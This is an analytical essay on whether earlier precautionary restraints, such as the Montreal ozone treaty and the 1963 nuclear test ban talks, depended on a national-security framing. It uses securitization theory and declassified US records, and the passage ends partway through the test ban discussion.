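# Did past precautionary successes need a security framing?

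## What is a security framing, and what would it mean to need one?

In September 1987 two dozen governments agreed in Montreal to cut their output of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. Diplomats and environmental officials did most of the bargaining, and they defended the treaty mainly as protection against skin cancer and damage to nature. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its negotiators answered to leaders who were trying to manage an arms race, although many citizens wanted the treaty because of radioactive fallout. Both agreements limited something that powerful people wanted to keep doing, but they differed in how officials described the danger and in who made the decisions. That difference now matters in practice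 to people who want democracies to limit AI before a catastrophe, because some of them believe that governments will act early only on a matter of national security. Whether the history of earlier technologies supports that belief depends a good deal on how one defines "security" and "needed".

Most dangers have several aspects, and a framing is a speaker's choice of which to put first when calling for action. That choice affects which values, officials and remedies seem relevant. A laboratory virus seems like a job for safety inspectors when it is presented as a hazard to staff and neighbours, but for an intelligence service when it is presented as a possible weapon. A security framing presents a danger as a threat to survival, grave enough to justify measures beyond the ordinary politics of legislation, regulation, lawsuits and open bargaining. The threat is to the nation's survival unless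 the speaker says otherwise.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard account comes from *Security* (1998), in which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued that security is a particular type of politics that can arise in almost any field. They named the process of moving an issue into that type of politics "securitization". Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School.

Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its survival. The thing under threat (the "referent object" in the literature) is most often the state, but it can be an industry, a nation's identity or a species. The speaker describes the threat as too urgent for normal procedure and asks for exceptional measures, such as war powers or the suspension of civil rights. An audience then has to accept both the description and the measures.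 Until it does, there is only a "securitizing move". *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, explains that acceptance depends on the speaker's legitimacy and the circumstances, among other things.

Wæver had already worked out the core of this in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, using an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin noticed that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, gets married by saying it. Wæver thought the word "security" works the same way when a representative of the state says it. By saying it, the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

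The size of a danger therefore does not settle whether it is a security issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet most societies take them as given. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview* from the mid-2000s, Buzan gave the example of rocks falling from space. Scientists knew how often they hit the planet, the technology to do something about them existed, and Buzan reckoned a person was more likely to die that way than in an aircraft. Yet nobody had securitized the danger anywhere, and Buzan did not know why. Military matters are not always security issues either. Buzan described Denmark's sending of peacekeepers to Bosnia as normal politics, a part of Danish foreign policy. The same could be true of much arms control.

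The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, reviewed two decades of research and found no agreed test of when an audience has accepted a claim. In the 1998 book, a claim needs only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. There may also be several audiences that disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair did not persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament. Balzacq and colleagues therefore separate moral support from a formal mandate, a distinction they credit to Paul Roe. The mandate is more useful for studying the history of restraint because it leaves a record.

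Members of the Copenhagen School mostly regard securitization as a misfortune because it lets leaders escape the usual checks, but they do not deny its power. Wæver quotes Buzan's remark that the national security label has enormous power to mobilize people, and that environmental dangers might call for such mobilization. Wæver also collected several objections to calling the environment a security issue. Security thinking assumes an opponent with hostile intentions, and hardly anyone degrades the environment on purpose. It gives the problem to a centralized state, which Richard Moss, one of the critics he cites, considered the wrong instrument for most environmental problems. It also divides people into "us" and "them", which draws attention away from the harm one's own country does. Buzan leaned towards making producers and consumers include environmental costs in their accounts. Other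 scholars have since replied that the climate crisis is dire enough to securitize anyway.

Most of these objections are conceptual, draw on few cases, and concern the drawbacks of a security framing. Someone who thinks governments need one relies on Buzan's remark about mobilization. That remark is a claim about what has moved governments to act, so historical cases can test it.

### Whose survival?

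Framing a danger as a threat to the nation can lead to the opposite policies from framing it as a threat to humanity. If a government fears that a rival will get a new weapon first, its natural response is to build the weapon faster and in secret, but if it fears that the weapon could kill everyone, its natural response is to limit all parties, including itself, and let inspectors in. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centered on humankind instead of the state, and warned that a policy centered on the state could make threats to humanity worse. Sears later argued in a dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that great powers fail to protect humanity when they fear one another more than the common danger.

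Scholars call the adoption of a survival-of-humanity framing macrosecuritization. The term comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), where it more broadly covers securitizations on a scale above the single state or nation, so Buzan counts the Cold War as one. The Copenhagen School had earlier paid little attention to that scale, reasoning that a speaker there has trouble finding an audience. This is a real difficulty for humanity as a whole, because no parliament represents it and the members of national parliaments answer to their own voters.

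Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that the job of defining humanity and deciding what its safety requires will fall to a security elite from the most powerful states, with habits formed in national defence. They also distinguish threats, which loom and lead directly to harm, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain and concern the conditions under which harm could arise. They argue that if governments apply the politics of emergency to risks, emergency measures may spread much further than anyone first intended. This is awkward for people who want a security framing so that governments act early. The earlier a government acts, the more likely the danger is still a risk in this sense, and the harder it will be to present it honestly as a threat.

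In practice speakers mix the two versions. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, separates them for nuclear weapons but grants that they are often intertwined, since a policy that lets civilization collapse also fails the nation. When a speaker appeals to both, the measures they support are better evidence than their words of which version they hold. A race for advantage indicates the national version. Limits on the speaker's own country are weak evidence for the other, because a government may accept them only to hold back a rival.

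### Health, environmental and humanitarian framings

A health or environmental framing presents a danger as harm to people's bodies or to nature, and treats it as a matter for regulators, courts and legislatures. A minister who predicts a million cancers from a chemical and asks parliament to ban it under ordinary law is making a health argument, even though the claim is as grim as many security claims. It becomes a security argument if the minister asks for emergency powers, saying the country will not survive without them. The subject matter does not determine the framing, and the 1998 book treats the environment as one of five fields in which securitization can occur.

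In a humanitarian framing, a weapon is unacceptable because of what it does to people, whatever its military use. Advocates can concede that the weapon works, and even that giving it up would put their own army at some disadvantage. The subject is military, and the officials involved often are too, but the argument is about the victims rather than the survival of any state.

### Three markers

The theory has no agreed test, so sorting historical cases requires visible signs. Three are usually available: the argument advocates made in public, the deciding forum (the office or body that settled the policy), and the instrument the government used, including how much of it was secret.

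| Marker | Suggests a security framing | Suggests another framing |
|---|---|---|
| Public argument | The nation, or humanity, may not survive | People will fall ill, nature will suffer, or a weapon is too cruel to use |
| Deciding forum | National security council, defence ministry | Domestic policy council, regulator, court, health or environment ministry |
| Instrument | Emergency order, classified programme, military force | Statute, licence, product ban, lawsuit, openly negotiated treaty |

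Some entries belong in neither column because a legislature can vote for a clean-air law or for a war, and heads of government make decisions on many kinds of issues.

The markers can conflict. Suppose a president tells voters that a ban will keep poison out of children's milk, while the national security council approves it to slow a rival's weapons programme, and the senate then ratifies it after open hearings. The public argument is about health, the forum is a security one, and the instrument belongs to ordinary politics. The test ban was somewhat like this. Putting such a case under one heading would hide this mix, which is the most interesting thing about it.

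The best marker also depends on the question. Politicians choose their public reasons to suit the audience, so a public argument shows what the speaker expected to persuade listeners. Minutes, memoranda and votes from the deciding forum are better evidence of what persuaded its members. The instrument shows whether anyone went beyond ordinary politics, even when there was no public speech. For example, Baele and Thomson describe research on how officials turned migration into a security matter through border walls, linked databases and new specialist agencies, without a grand declaration.

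### What counts as a precautionary success

A precautionary success is a restraint that governments, firms or scientists adopted before the worst harm occurred or was proved, and kept long enough to reduce the danger. There are three ways to measure it.

How early a restraint came can be judged by how much harm had occurred, how strong the evidence was, and how far the technology had spread. A government may act after people have begun to die but before scientists have established the cause, or after the science is firm but before much damage has occurred. Limiting a technology that nobody has built yet burdens its developers less than limiting an established industry, but advocates of the limit have less evidence to support their fears.

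Depth is the gap between what people did under the restraint and what they would have done without it. A ban on something no one wanted to do has no depth, however broad its text. The test ban left underground testing legal, so counting only explosions in the air would give it a different grade for depth than counting all explosions.

Whether a restraint outlived the leaders who agreed to it, or the conditions that made it easy to keep, is a better sign of how lasting it was than the date it formally lapsed, if it did. A treaty that a party secretly breaks may stay in force for decades and restrain very little.

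A case can do well on one measure and badly on another. It is also unavoidably hard to prove that a restraint prevented harm, because a sceptic may reply that the harm would never have occurred. Records of emissions, tests or stockpiles at least show that behaviour changed.

### Three meanings of "needed"

The statement that precautionary successes need a security framing could mean at least three things.

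The universal claim is that no precautionary success ever came without a security framing, or P(*S* | no *F*) = 0, where *S* is a precautionary success and *F* is a security framing. One clean counterexample refutes this. In a clean counterexample, all three markers point away from security and the restraint did well on all three measures. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can answer that security officials were behind the restraint, or that it was not much of a success.

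The military-value claim is narrower. It holds that no success came without a security framing when the technology was useful to armed forces. With *M* for military value, P(*S* | no *F*, *M*) = 0. A ban on a household chemical can't refute this, even if security played no part in it. A counterexample would have to be a technology that armed forces wanted but that was restricted on health, environmental or humanitarian grounds. Such cases are seldom clear-cut, because defence officials nearly always take part in discussions about weapons. If their participation alone counted as a security framing, almost no case could refute the claim. A fair test is whether their arguments decided the outcome or they opposed the restriction and lost.

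The better-odds claim is that a security framing makes success likelier or faster when other factors are equal, such as the cost of giving up the technology, its military value and the strength of the evidence. No single case can refute this. Suppose there are twenty dangers, alike in these respects. Advocates present ten as security issues, and governments restrain six of them. Advocates present the other ten in other ways, and governments restrain three. Those three successes refute the universal claim, but the success rate is still twice as high with a security framing. Evidence against the better-odds claim would have to come from a comparison that included failures and showed that governments restrained similar dangers as often, and as soon after the first credible warning, without a security framing as with one.

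Such comparisons are hard to make well because there are few cases and advocates do not choose their framings at random. A security framing will look less effective than it is if advocates reserve it for technologies with military value, where each side is afraid to disarm first, and more effective than it is if they use it mostly when the public is already alarmed.

All three claims also depend on how security is defined. Wæver complained in 1995 that scholars who kept adding to the list of security issues would end up with the whole political agenda on it. Under a definition that loose, any grave warning is a security framing, so the universal claim is true but uninformative. The strict 1998 definition requires exceptional measures, so a treaty about warheads that a legislature debates and ratifies in the normal way is ordinary politics, and the universal claim is easily refuted. The markers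 help here mainly because anyone using them to make the claim has to specify which part of a security framing brought about the success: the argument, the officials or the emergency powers.

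## How was the ozone layer protected?

The Montreal treaty of 1987 is the obvious candidate for a counterexample to the claim that every precautionary success needed a security framing. But even a treaty about health could have come about because security officials wanted it for their own reasons. Declassified papers make it possible to check this for the United States, which pressed for the treaty harder than any other large producer of ozone-depleting chemicals.

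### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, well above the weather, where it absorbs nearly all of the most harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry took up in the 1930s to replace toxic or flammable gases, are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom:

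Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is unchanged after the second reaction and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine from halons, related chemicals used to put out fires, acts in much the same way. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind around the continent traps frigid air where clouds form, and that reactions involving the cloud particles make the destruction possible.

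When there is less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it damages the DNA of skin cells and makes cancer more likely. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 1 to 2% more cases of melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers, and 0.8 to 1.5% more deaths from it. Melanoma was then killing about 5,000 Americans a year, and other skin cancers about 4,000. These figures come from a White House background paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The paper describes the evidence on melanoma as mixed, since people who worked outdoors got it less often than people who worked indoors.

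### The evidence at each step

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. They had a chemical explanation but no measurements of ozone loss, yet that December they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. In 1975 American consumers began to boycott the sprays, as Morris recounts in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*. Officials who wanted a ban pointed to the unequal stakes, which Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, described as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the EPA could act on ozone without full proof, and a ban on most CFC sprays took effect in 1978.

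This first restraint came four years after the hypothesis, before anyone had observed the harm. It was fairly cheap, because manufacturers quickly found other propellants. According to Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), the United States was the largest producer, and its ban was enough to level off world emissions for a few years. Emissions then rose as other uses of CFCs grew. Canada and a few Nordic countries had passed similar bans, but France, Italy and Britain, which exported products containing CFCs, opposed international limits.

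In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which acknowledged a potential danger and committed them to cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. By 1987 the seasonal loss had reached 40 to 50%. No model had predicted the seasonal loss, and some scientists proposed rival explanations that did not involve CFCs. An expedition in late 1986 concluded only that chlorine chemistry "probably" played an important role.

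Elsewhere, the measurements disagreed. Ground stations with records going back to 1960 found no trend in ozone. Satellites had detected a decline since 1978, but the White House paper listed sensor drift, a volcanic eruption and changes in the sun as possible causes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before these questions were settled. The evidence that chlorine was the main cause of the hole came the following month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In March 1988, an expert panel announced losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere.

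Writers on the treaty disagree about whether the ozone hole influenced the negotiators. Morris says that it gravely worried the press, the public and policymakers. The timing fits, since talks on binding limits resumed in December 1986 and ended nine months later. Militello thinks the hole had a negligible effect on the talks, and gives more credit to American scientists and the UN Environment Programme, who had been building the case since the 1970s. The White House papers support Militello, at least on the formal argument. In May 1987 cabinet members read that the cause of the hole was "not established" and that its implications for the rest of the world, "if any", were unknown. The forecasts of cancer deaths they were given did not depend on the hole. The United States had also proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays around 1983, before anyone had reported a hole.

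The ozone hole may still have had an indirect effect. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in June 1987 of intense interest from Congress and the media, and the huge, unexplained hole presumably contributed to that interest. I would conclude only that the hole made the talks harder to neglect, while the case for cuts of a particular size rested on older theory.

### A split cabinet

In November 1986 the State Department authorized its negotiators to seek a freeze on CFCs and halons, followed by cuts that might reach 95%. Because a treaty would need domestic regulations, the White House oversaw the matter through the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee that Attorney General Edwin Meese chaired. By April 1987 the chairman of the international talks had drafted a compromise that began with a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by an automatic 20% cut and then a further 30% cut.

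The council split over this text. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that obtains declassified records, describes a coalition around Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, with allies in the departments of Commerce and Agriculture, the budget office and the White House science office. The coalition again questioned whether the science was good enough and opposed the further 30% cut. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because it would give a false sense that governments had done enough.

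Hodel's department also argued that, because Americans had given up CFC sprays in 1978, it was only fair for Europe and Japan to do the same before anyone scheduled more cuts. Negroponte (1987), an assistant secretary of state, reported in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* that other governments had already rejected this idea. Americans still used more CFCs per head than Europeans, and most of the long-lived CFCs that would go on damaging the ozone layer had come from American production. Negroponte urged Shultz to intervene.

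In a confidential letter to Meese on 1 June, Shultz conceded that scientific certainty was probably unattainable and called the existing position a prudent approach to risk (U.S. Department of State, 1987). He warned that reversing it would embarrass the country abroad, cause a backlash at home, and risk controls on the United States alone, which he considered the worst outcome for American industry and consumers.

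That risk was real because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on further domestic controls by 1 December 1987. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action. Yet the United States accounted for only 27% of world use, so controls at home would have burdened American firms without saving the ozone layer. If officials who disliked regulation blocked the treaty, they might still get American regulation, with no matching limits on foreign competitors.

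Meese replied the next day that he understood the concern about delay, but he kept the matter in the council on a faster timetable (Office of the Attorney General, 1987). A week later, the U.S. Department of State (1987) drew up talking points that repeated Shultz's offer to take the dispute to the president. The enclosures included a Senate resolution.

### The economists' memo

The Council of Economic Advisers, which gives the president economic analysis, had meanwhile estimated the value of the proposed cuts. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, used the EPA's forecast of skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075 to put a dollar value on the deaths that each step of the cuts would avoid.

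| Step | US deaths avoided | Value in 1987 dollars | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, then 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | No separate figure |

The estimated benefits of $1,328 billion are 102 times the costs of $13 billion, which Moore rounded to a benefit-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. Both rows imply a value of roughly $1.3 million per life. The $13 billion figure was deliberately high. Industry expected a freeze to cost about $1 billion up to 2000, and the EPA estimated that a 30% cut would cost no more than $4 billion over the same period.

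Moore called the estimated benefits a lower bound because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to crops and fisheries. But the estimate could also have been too high. The forecast assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun and, as the council's economists acknowledged, that doctors would not get better at treating cancer. It also relied on atmospheric models that predicted far less ozone at high altitudes than had been measured. Still, the estimated benefits were 100 times the costs. If the true number of deaths had been a twentieth of the forecast and the cost twice as high, the benefits would still have been about two and a half times the costs.

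The case for the further 30% cut, which the cabinet was fighting about, was less clear. The cut accounted for only 7% of the lives saved in the combined estimate. Moore said its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller, but it still appeared justified. By his figures, it would have been worth doing at any cost up to $106 billion, about eight times the highest cost estimate for the first step.

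Many of the deaths that regulation could prevent lay decades ahead, so the case for it depended heavily on how officials counted future lives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death avoided in 75 years counts for about a fortieth of one avoided today. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, writes that officials recognized this as an ethical question and adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Under that principle, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

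The assumption about behaviour also mattered politically. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter unsympathetic to Hodel, attributed to him the idea that Americans could protect themselves with sun cream and dark glasses, and recounted how Congress laughed at it. In their notes for the council's meeting on 20 May, the economists answered more soberly that people value being able to go outside without covering up, so staying out of the sun is itself a loss.

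### Reagan's decision

The council met with Reagan on 18 June. The economists began their talking points, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), by admitting that they had been sceptical and comparing environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. They then explained why the data had changed their minds. They mentioned avoidable deaths, harm to future generations, the low cost of controls, and the danger that Congress or the courts would force the United States to act alone while other producers got a free ride.

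That day Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported, including the automatic second cut, and had overruled Hodel.

It is uncertain what persuaded Reagan in those six days, since the initials record only his choice. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, credited Shultz's behind-the-scenes interventions. Researchers at the National Security Archive think the economists' analysis must also have mattered, which is plausible but an inference. They also note that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives that month, and that Reagan had had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987. None of the explanations on record involves a threat to the nation's survival.

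### Applying the three markers

The public and private arguments were about cancer, the environment, cost, competitiveness and diplomatic reputation. Militello, the main dissenter, holds that American economic primacy and security were at stake for the government and big business. But his evidence is mostly about trade and about exporting American regulatory standards so that foreign firms would face them too. That is national self-interest, and it counts as a security framing only under a very loose definition. Some scholars class ozone as a survival-of-humanity case, but the officials who settled US policy assessed it in terms of deaths and money.

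The Domestic Policy Council handled the ozone treaty until the matter reached the president, though security officials took part and some of them helped. The State Department led the argument for a strong treaty. The deputy secretary of defence and the executive secretary of the National Security Council attended the meeting on 20 May, and Negroponte told Shultz that National Security Council staff agreed with his advice to write to Meese. But the records contain no sign that a military argument decided the matter. The State Department historians Poster and Howard included it in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLI, Global Issues II*, a volume on "non-military issues".

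All three markers point away from a security framing, although the White House's secrecy fits that conclusion least well. The White House put Reagan's instructions in a classified memo, chose not to publicize the decision, and wanted the negotiators to report back through classified channels. But the memo contained a bargaining position of a freeze, two cuts, trade restrictions and a delay for poorer countries, and governments often hide such positions from the other side in a negotiation. The staff also wanted to keep the cabinet quarrel out of the newspapers. Nobody used the secrecy to escape ordinary politics, and the Senate approved the finished treaty unanimously in March 1988.

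### What the treaty asked of firms and governments

American industry had changed its position before Reagan decided. About 500 producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980 to lobby against regulation, but in 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits. Militello mentions the companies' bad publicity and their hope that a treaty would be milder than domestic law. A scientific assessment published that year also influenced them.

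The companies did not have replacements ready for every use. DuPont, a leading producer, estimated that substitutes would take five or six years to reach the market and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. But CFCs were a tiny part of the price of most finished products. Shultz told Meese that industry could absorb the first cut with existing alternatives, and that 8 to 12 years was a comfortable period for developing new ones to meet the second. Industry had officially endorsed only a freeze, and in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed itself three weeks later, after the report of ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

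To press countries to join the treaty, the negotiators agreed that members would stop buying the controlled chemicals, and later products containing them, from non-members. Countries that refused to join would therefore lose export markets. The second cut would happen automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it. An earlier option would have required a majority to vote for the cut, so opponents could have blocked it by doing nothing. Regular scientific reviews allowed members to add chemicals and speed up the schedule.

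Poorer countries needed a different incentive. The White House paper predicted that skin cancer would matter little to many of them, because darker skin gives some protection against the most common kinds. They also used few CFCs and wanted refrigeration. The treaty therefore gave them ten extra years to comply and let their CFC use grow in the meantime. American officials worried that such concessions, if fully used, could double the world's permitted output. In 1990 the members added a fund to help pay for the change, and it is still running. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money.

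Halons were the chemicals that mattered most to armed forces, which used them to put out fires in vehicles and aircraft. The White House paper noted support for "freezing but not reducing halons, given its defense uses", and the 1987 treaty did that. The limits were weaker where the military had an interest, though it had no blanket exemption. The treaty's members later ended new halon production as well, leaving essential users to draw on recycled stocks.

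### Recovery and remaining leaks

The original cuts would not have been enough. In September 1988, before the treaty had taken effect, EPA head Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Members tightened the schedule repeatedly from 1990 on. By November 2026 they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Every country has ratified the treaty.

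This is a deep restraint that has lasted almost four decades. Governments adopted it after the ozone hole had opened but before scientists had proved the cause. Researchers who modelled a world without it found that ozone loss would be severe across the globe by the middle of this century. The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Together with the markers, these results refute the universal claim but not the military-value claim, since armed forces had little use for most of the products involved and were treated more leniently on halons.

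The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last so long in the air. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before the hole. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

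The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. NOAA and NASA scientists calculate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

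Members have not always complied. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned foam-blowing agent, rose after 2012 although governments reported almost no production. Atmospheric scientists detected the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A similar gap between reports and measurements now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The treaty has covered HFC-23 since members extended it to some substitutes that warm the climate. In November 2026, members asked for more analysis of the gap but failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade.

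The treaty also has a legal gap because it does not count ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment, which found larger emissions from these feedstocks than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research that suggests feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade.

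## Was the 1963 test ban won by fear of fallout or by arms control?

Nuclear tests mattered far more to armed forces than CFCs did, because weapons designers in the 1950s relied on tests to develop new warheads. The military-value claim holds that governments restrain militarily useful technology only under a security framing. The treaty of August 1963 would count against this claim if fear of radioactive pollution ended tests that generals wanted. Historians disagree about how much that fear mattered, and both sides can quote the treaty to support their view.

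### Fallout and its opponents

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter, radioactive ones. If the fireball touches the ground, these atoms stick to vaporized soil, and much of this debris falls within a day or so, mostly downwind. A very large bomb also throws fine debris into the stratosphere, which drifts down over the whole planet for months or years. This fallout includes strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Strontium behaves much like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's growing bones, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. Radioactive iodine also reaches people through milk and collects in the thyroid, though most of it decays within weeks.

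Many people first heard of fallout in 1954, after an American test called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what the testers expected and about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. A military study from that May, which Burr and Montford (2003) include in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, found dangerous contamination over roughly 5,000 square miles. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. Japanese officials then checked tuna against very strict limits to reassure shoppers. As Higuchi recounts in *Political Fallout*, they found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic, and housewives led the protest movement that grew out of it. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill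 agreement" on test explosions (quoted by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University).

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested the bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. Outside scientists were divided. In June 1956 an American and a British committee published similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. According to Higuchi, this disagreement made fallout a firm part of the test-ban debate, because advocates of arms control could now demand a halt to testing as a precaution.

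*The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Békés, 2018) reports that the American chemist Linus Pauling launched a petition against testing in 1957, and that more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed it. The following year, scientists and citizens in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Teeth absorb strontium as they form, so their strontium content reflects what a child ate and drank years earlier. The survey eventually gathered over 320,000 teeth, and Békés reports that strontium-90 rose a hundredfold among children born between 1945 and 1965. Much of that evidence came too late to influence the treaty, since children born in the 1960s still had their milk teeth in 1963, but the first results appeared in 1961. That year, more than 50,000 women marched against testing in over 60 cities.

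The number of people killed by fallout is still uncertain, and the leaders who negotiated the treaty had neither of the estimates below. A 2001 study by two US health agencies, which Burr and Montford describe as tentative, suggested that the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Békés cites a much higher worldwide figure of up to 430,000 deaths by 2000, from a 1991 study co-published by a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Nobody can identify the victims, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. Researchers instead estimate the dose a population received and multiply it by a risk per unit of dose, but scientists still disagree about how large that risk is at low doses.

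### Five years of talks

The talks began as an attempt to end all tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests, which put pressure on President Dwight Eisenhower to respond. That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped testing for nearly three years while their diplomats tried to make the pause permanent.

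Underground tests were the main obstacle. An explosion in the air leaves debris that other countries can sample, but one deep underground mostly shakes the earth, as a small earthquake does. American and British officials therefore wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from tests than the Geneva scientists had thought. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

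Sceptics based a second argument on a calculation by Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, that a bomb set off inside a huge cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that decoupling might weaken the signal 200-fold, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Digging the cavity would have been very difficult, since even a 10-kiloton test needed a hole of about a million cubic metres.

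The two sides bargained for years over the number of inspections to allow on Soviet territory.

| Date | US and British position (visits a year) | Soviet position (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from late in the year |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

In early 1963 President John F. Kennedy privately authorized his negotiators to settle for five inspections a year, which left the two sides only two inspections apart. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, because other disputes remained. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the inspectors spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively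 weak position".

A treaty that left out underground tests would avoid the dispute. John McCone, head of the AEC, proposed one in January 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that it was politically impossible, because the Soviets could break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. Eisenhower offered an atmospheric ban that April anyway, and Khrushchev rejected it in favour of a ban on all tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, renewed the offer in September 1961, days after the Soviet Union had resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, and again in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both times. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) counts a record 178 tests by the nuclear powers in 1962.

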